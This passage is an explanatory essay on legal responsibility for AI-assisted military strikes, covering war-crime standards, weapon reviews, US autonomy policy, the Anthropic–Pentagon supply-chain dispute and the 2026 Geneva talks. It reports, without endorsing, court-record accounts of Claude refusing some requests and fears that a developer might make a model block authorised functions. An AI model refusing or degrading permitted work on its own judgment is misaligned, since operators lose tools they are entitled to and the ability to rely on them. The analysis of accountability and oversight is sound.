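An attack can break the law of war without being a war crime. To convict the officer of the war crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. An honest belief that the tanker was a launcher would therefore defeat the charge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader test in the Galić case in 2003, holding that recklessness was enough but negligence was not.

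Under the broader test, an officer could be liable for approving a strike without looking further after reading that most alarms in the region were false, whereas one who had never seen an error rate was at most careless. This gives staff an incentive not to ask how often the detector is wrong, because those who don't ask are harder to prosecute.

National military law has lesser offences. American prosecutors could consider dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, which don't require intent, but they rarely bring such charges over airstrikes. After a US gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel but charged none of them with a crime because it concluded that the mistake was unintentional. It punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

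One way a commander can be responsible is through command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes by people under their effective control. Prosecutors have to show that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't apply if a subordinate officer made an honest mistake, because there was no crime. It also doesn't apply to the detection software, because software can't commit a crime.

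The other way is through the commander's own decisions, which fits the tanker case better. A commander may have been personally reckless if they kept using the detector after scouts had reported that it confused tankers with launchers, or if they set a pace that left 40 seconds for each target. To prove it, prosecutors would need the scouts' reports, the test results and evidence that the commander had seen them.

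### The state and the developer

A case against the state is easier to make. The law treats the conduct of its armed forces as the state's own, and nobody has to prove that the officer meant to kill civilians. The families' government would still have to show that the attack broke a rule, most likely the duty to take precautions. If the officer took every feasible precaution and still killed three people, the state may not have broken any rule.

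Finding a court is the next difficulty. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A country's courts usually grant immunity to foreign armed forces. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

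Families of the passengers on Flight 655 also sued in the United States, and the defendants included companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars claims arising from combat, and the court extended this protection to the companies. Contractors also have a more general defence, set out by the Supreme Court in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. It protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.

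The detector's developer would therefore be most vulnerable if it had known from its own tests about the confusion with milk tankers and had not disclosed it. Even then, it may be unclear who made the mistake. Companies that train models on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform can't view the frames, so an error in a company's model could come from a tanker that the ministry mislabelled. The army may also have retrained the model since buying it.

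### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the idea to autonomous weapons by ruling out each party who might be blamed. He argues that a developer is not responsible if it warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, because the buyer accepted that risk. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine chose it, but punishing a machine would be meaningless. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

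The usual reply is that existing law already covers responsibility for such mistakes. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town can be held responsible for risking other people's lives, much like one who orders soldiers to fire blindly. The state is responsible for its forces in any case. This is a strong objection to Sparrow's treatment of the commander, since unpredictability seems like a reason to blame whoever accepted it.

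It is weaker for the tanker, because state responsibility requires a breach and command responsibility requires a crime. If the developer, the commander and the officer each acted reasonably, there may be neither, and the law may not hold anyone responsible for the three deaths.

That could happen long before anyone used a detector, because the law of war has always tolerated reasonable mistakes. Inquiries into the Kunduz and Kabul strikes ended without criminal charges. But software could lead to more mistakes being judged reasonable. An officer who attacks a tanker after a careless look through binoculars has been negligent, but relying on a detector that the army has tested and approved looks much more reasonable, so killing the driver becomes an excusable error.

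Blame can also fall wrongly on someone who had little control over the system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". An officer who has 40 seconds to review a target and isn't told the system's error rate fits this description quite well.

One proposed remedy is to drop the need to prove a breach. Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. The tanker driver's family would benefit only if the rule also covered strikes that a person had approved. Such a rule would give the state a financial reason to find out who should have acted differently, though it wouldn't identify them itself.

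### What an inquiry would need

Most of these arguments turn on facts that disappear quickly unless somebody saves them.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The original frame, and the screen as the officer saw it | Whether a careful person could have recognised a tanker |
| The model version, threshold and settings | Whether the detector gives the same label when investigators run it again |
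| The score, and the boxes that fell below the threshold | Whether the software had also proposed "truck" |
| The review log, with times | Who looked, for how long, and which other sources they opened |
| Test results and reports of earlier false alarms | What the commander and developer knew |
| Edits, overrides and objections | Whether somebody raised a doubt and who dismissed it |

The model version is easy to overlook. If engineers retrain the detector the night after the strike and the new version correctly labels the tanker "truck", investigators who test the new version may conclude that the officer ignored a correct label. What the officer's screen showed also matters, because the drone's full-resolution frame could show the dairy's name on the tank while the officer saw only a small cropped copy.

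Storing all this would take little space. The largest YOLO26 detector has 55.7 million adjustable numbers, which occupy about 111 megabytes at two bytes each, so saving a new version every night would require about 41 gigabytes a year. A minute of video at 5 megabits a second is 37.5 megabytes, so saving a minute for each of 1,000 targets would require 37.5 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone holds.

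The Pentagon already requires similar records in software development. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to generate or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction does not govern strikes, but it shows that the department considers this kind of record practical.

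Strikes by weapons that choose their own targets are harder to investigate. The explosion destroys the onboard computer, and a drone with no link to its crew sends back no video. Investigators would then have only what the crew saved before launch, such as the model, the search area and the list of targets.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

States are supposed to catch some of these problems before a war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a formal review procedure.

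Reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use, not each strike. They would ask whether a drone with a detector can be aimed at a particular military objective, and under what conditions its effects become indiscriminate. A drone that reliably distinguishes launchers from tankers in open desert might pass on the condition that crews use it only there. It is less settled whether a review must cover a detector that only draws boxes around objects on a screen. It could count as a "means" of warfare because officers select targets with it, or just as an aid to intelligence, like binoculars.

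Retraining a drone's software makes its legal review outdated. Suppose lawyers approved a version that mistook 1 in 1,000 ordinary vehicles for launchers. Engineers then retrain it with pictures of snow, and the new version finds more launchers but mistakes 1 in 100 ordinary vehicles for them. For every 100,000 ordinary vehicles, false alarms rise from about 100 to about 1,000. The drone looks the same and has the same name, but the lawyers based their conclusion on the old error rate.

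The US directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates, but it doesn't specify when the results should lead to a new legal review. A workable rule would have lawyers approve limits in advance, such as a maximum false-alarm rate for each type of terrain, and repeat the review whenever an updated system exceeds one.

Recent American policy on shooting down drones shows the pressure to speed up legal review. Under a memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A camera is a passive sensor, so lawyers might examine the interceptor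 closely but barely review the detector that chooses its target.

The services also may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Whether they can review a retrained system again therefore depends on whether officials treat retraining as a material change. Officials may not know if it is one until they have tested the new version. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance.

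Monitoring the software after a unit starts using it would catch some of what a review misses, but it may not happen. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

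### What US policy asks of a person

No general American rule requires a person to approve every target. The main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In their view, people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A drone that searches a well-scouted square kilometre without a link to its operator could therefore satisfy the directive.

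According to Lawfare, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 only determines when a system needs an extra review, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it bans certain weapons. Senior officials conduct the review before development and again before fielding. They can skip it for a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, drafted in the U.S. Congress, would require notice of such waivers.

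No matter how long the officer looked, the strike on the milk tanker wouldn't trigger the extra review, because an officer selected the target. The officer would still have had a general duty under the directive to use weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 revision kept this duty.

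Policy shifted towards faster adoption of AI in January 2026, when Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. The strategy requires officials to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days.

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April but didn't publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human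 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if the official meant today's systems and the doctrine describes future ones.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will stay in the directive. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action, and a person can do both without approving anything in advance.

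Critics of the old text want different changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system, so the rules would cover the detector and the ranking of targets even when an officer gives the final approval.

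### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" terms led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the Pentagon argues that commanders have to know a tool will perform a lawful task when they need it. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Officials objected to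 the uncertainty that the company's open restrictions created, but didn't accuse it of secret sabotage.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A commander shouldn't discover in the middle of an operation that a supplier has ruled out a lawful order, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide which lawful operations to carry out. But a lawful use of a model can still be unreliable. The developer may know much better than the customer how often its model fails, and if it believes the model will select milk tankers as targets, it has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon didn't need to call the company a security risk, since it could have bought another model.

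In late February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The company challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under the first law, which defines such a risk mainly in terms of an adversary that might sabotage a system. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them.

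The second law is broader, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

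Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it a week later and warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it on defence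 work.

The June memorandum applies the Pentagon's position to every supplier. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but allows waivers of up to a year.

However the case ends, it will not affect strikes like the one on the milk tanker. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered that strike, because a person approved it.

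### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks.

Delegates could start from the "elements for an instrument" that the convention's expert group had agreed on in September, though the group had not decided whether the instrument should be legally binding. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed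 formal negotiations on binding rules.

The expert group will continue its work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The conference's president said the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

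The United States, Russia and Israel opposed adopting binding rules on the proposed timetable, Khaama Press reports, citing Reuters. Washington and Moscow have long argued that the existing law of armed conflict is enough. Russia apparently went further than the United States at the conference, since the Guardian, as relayed by Головне в Україні, said that Moscow obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. Ukraine, which is developing some of these weapons, was among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one.

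About 100 countries favoured binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Many of them have no vote in Geneva because the convention has only 128 parties. Its decisions also require consensus. Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state can block them. Campaigners obtained the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines in roughly this way, by negotiating it outside the convention. The United States and Russia have never joined the ban.

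The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest (Anews). Under that proposal, a drone that searches for launchers by itself might remain lawful within limits on where and how an army uses it, but one that searches for infantry would be banned.

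Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already applies to these weapons. A crew can violate that law by sending a drone into a village without knowing what it will attack. The Red Cross responds that attackers can't comply reliably if they can't predict a weapon's effects. A specific limit, such as one on the size of the search area, would also be easier to enforce than a rule that depends on what was feasible at the time.

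### Why an approved strike falls outside the talks

All these proposals concern weapons that attack "without anyone having to approve the strike", as Anews puts it. But a person approved the strike on the milk tanker. Israeli officers reportedly approved strikes after about 20 seconds per name, and US officers approved strikes in Iran using Maven. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave all of these strikes to the existing law of war.

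This makes the boundary fairly easy to cross. If a treaty banned drones that pick people as targets, an army could send each detection to an operator, who has two seconds to press "approve", and argue that a person now selects the target, even though the operator might exercise little judgement. The Geneva experts could prevent this by specifying what an approval must involve, such as enough time and information to refuse.

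Decision-support systems would be difficult to include in the treaty. Maven can combine a map, a search tool and a list of aircraft, and negotiators would have to decide which of those functions count as part of an attack. States that already refuse binding rules on autonomous weapons would be very unlikely to accept inspection of their targeting databases. The CSIS proposal to treat the kill chain as a weapon might work better in national policy, where one government can define its own systems and change the definition later.

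Some weaker international commitments do cover this software. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It asks them to test military AI systems throughout their use and to train users to understand the systems' limits and be less prone to automation bias. It isn't legally binding, so the tanker driver's family couldn't rely on it in court.
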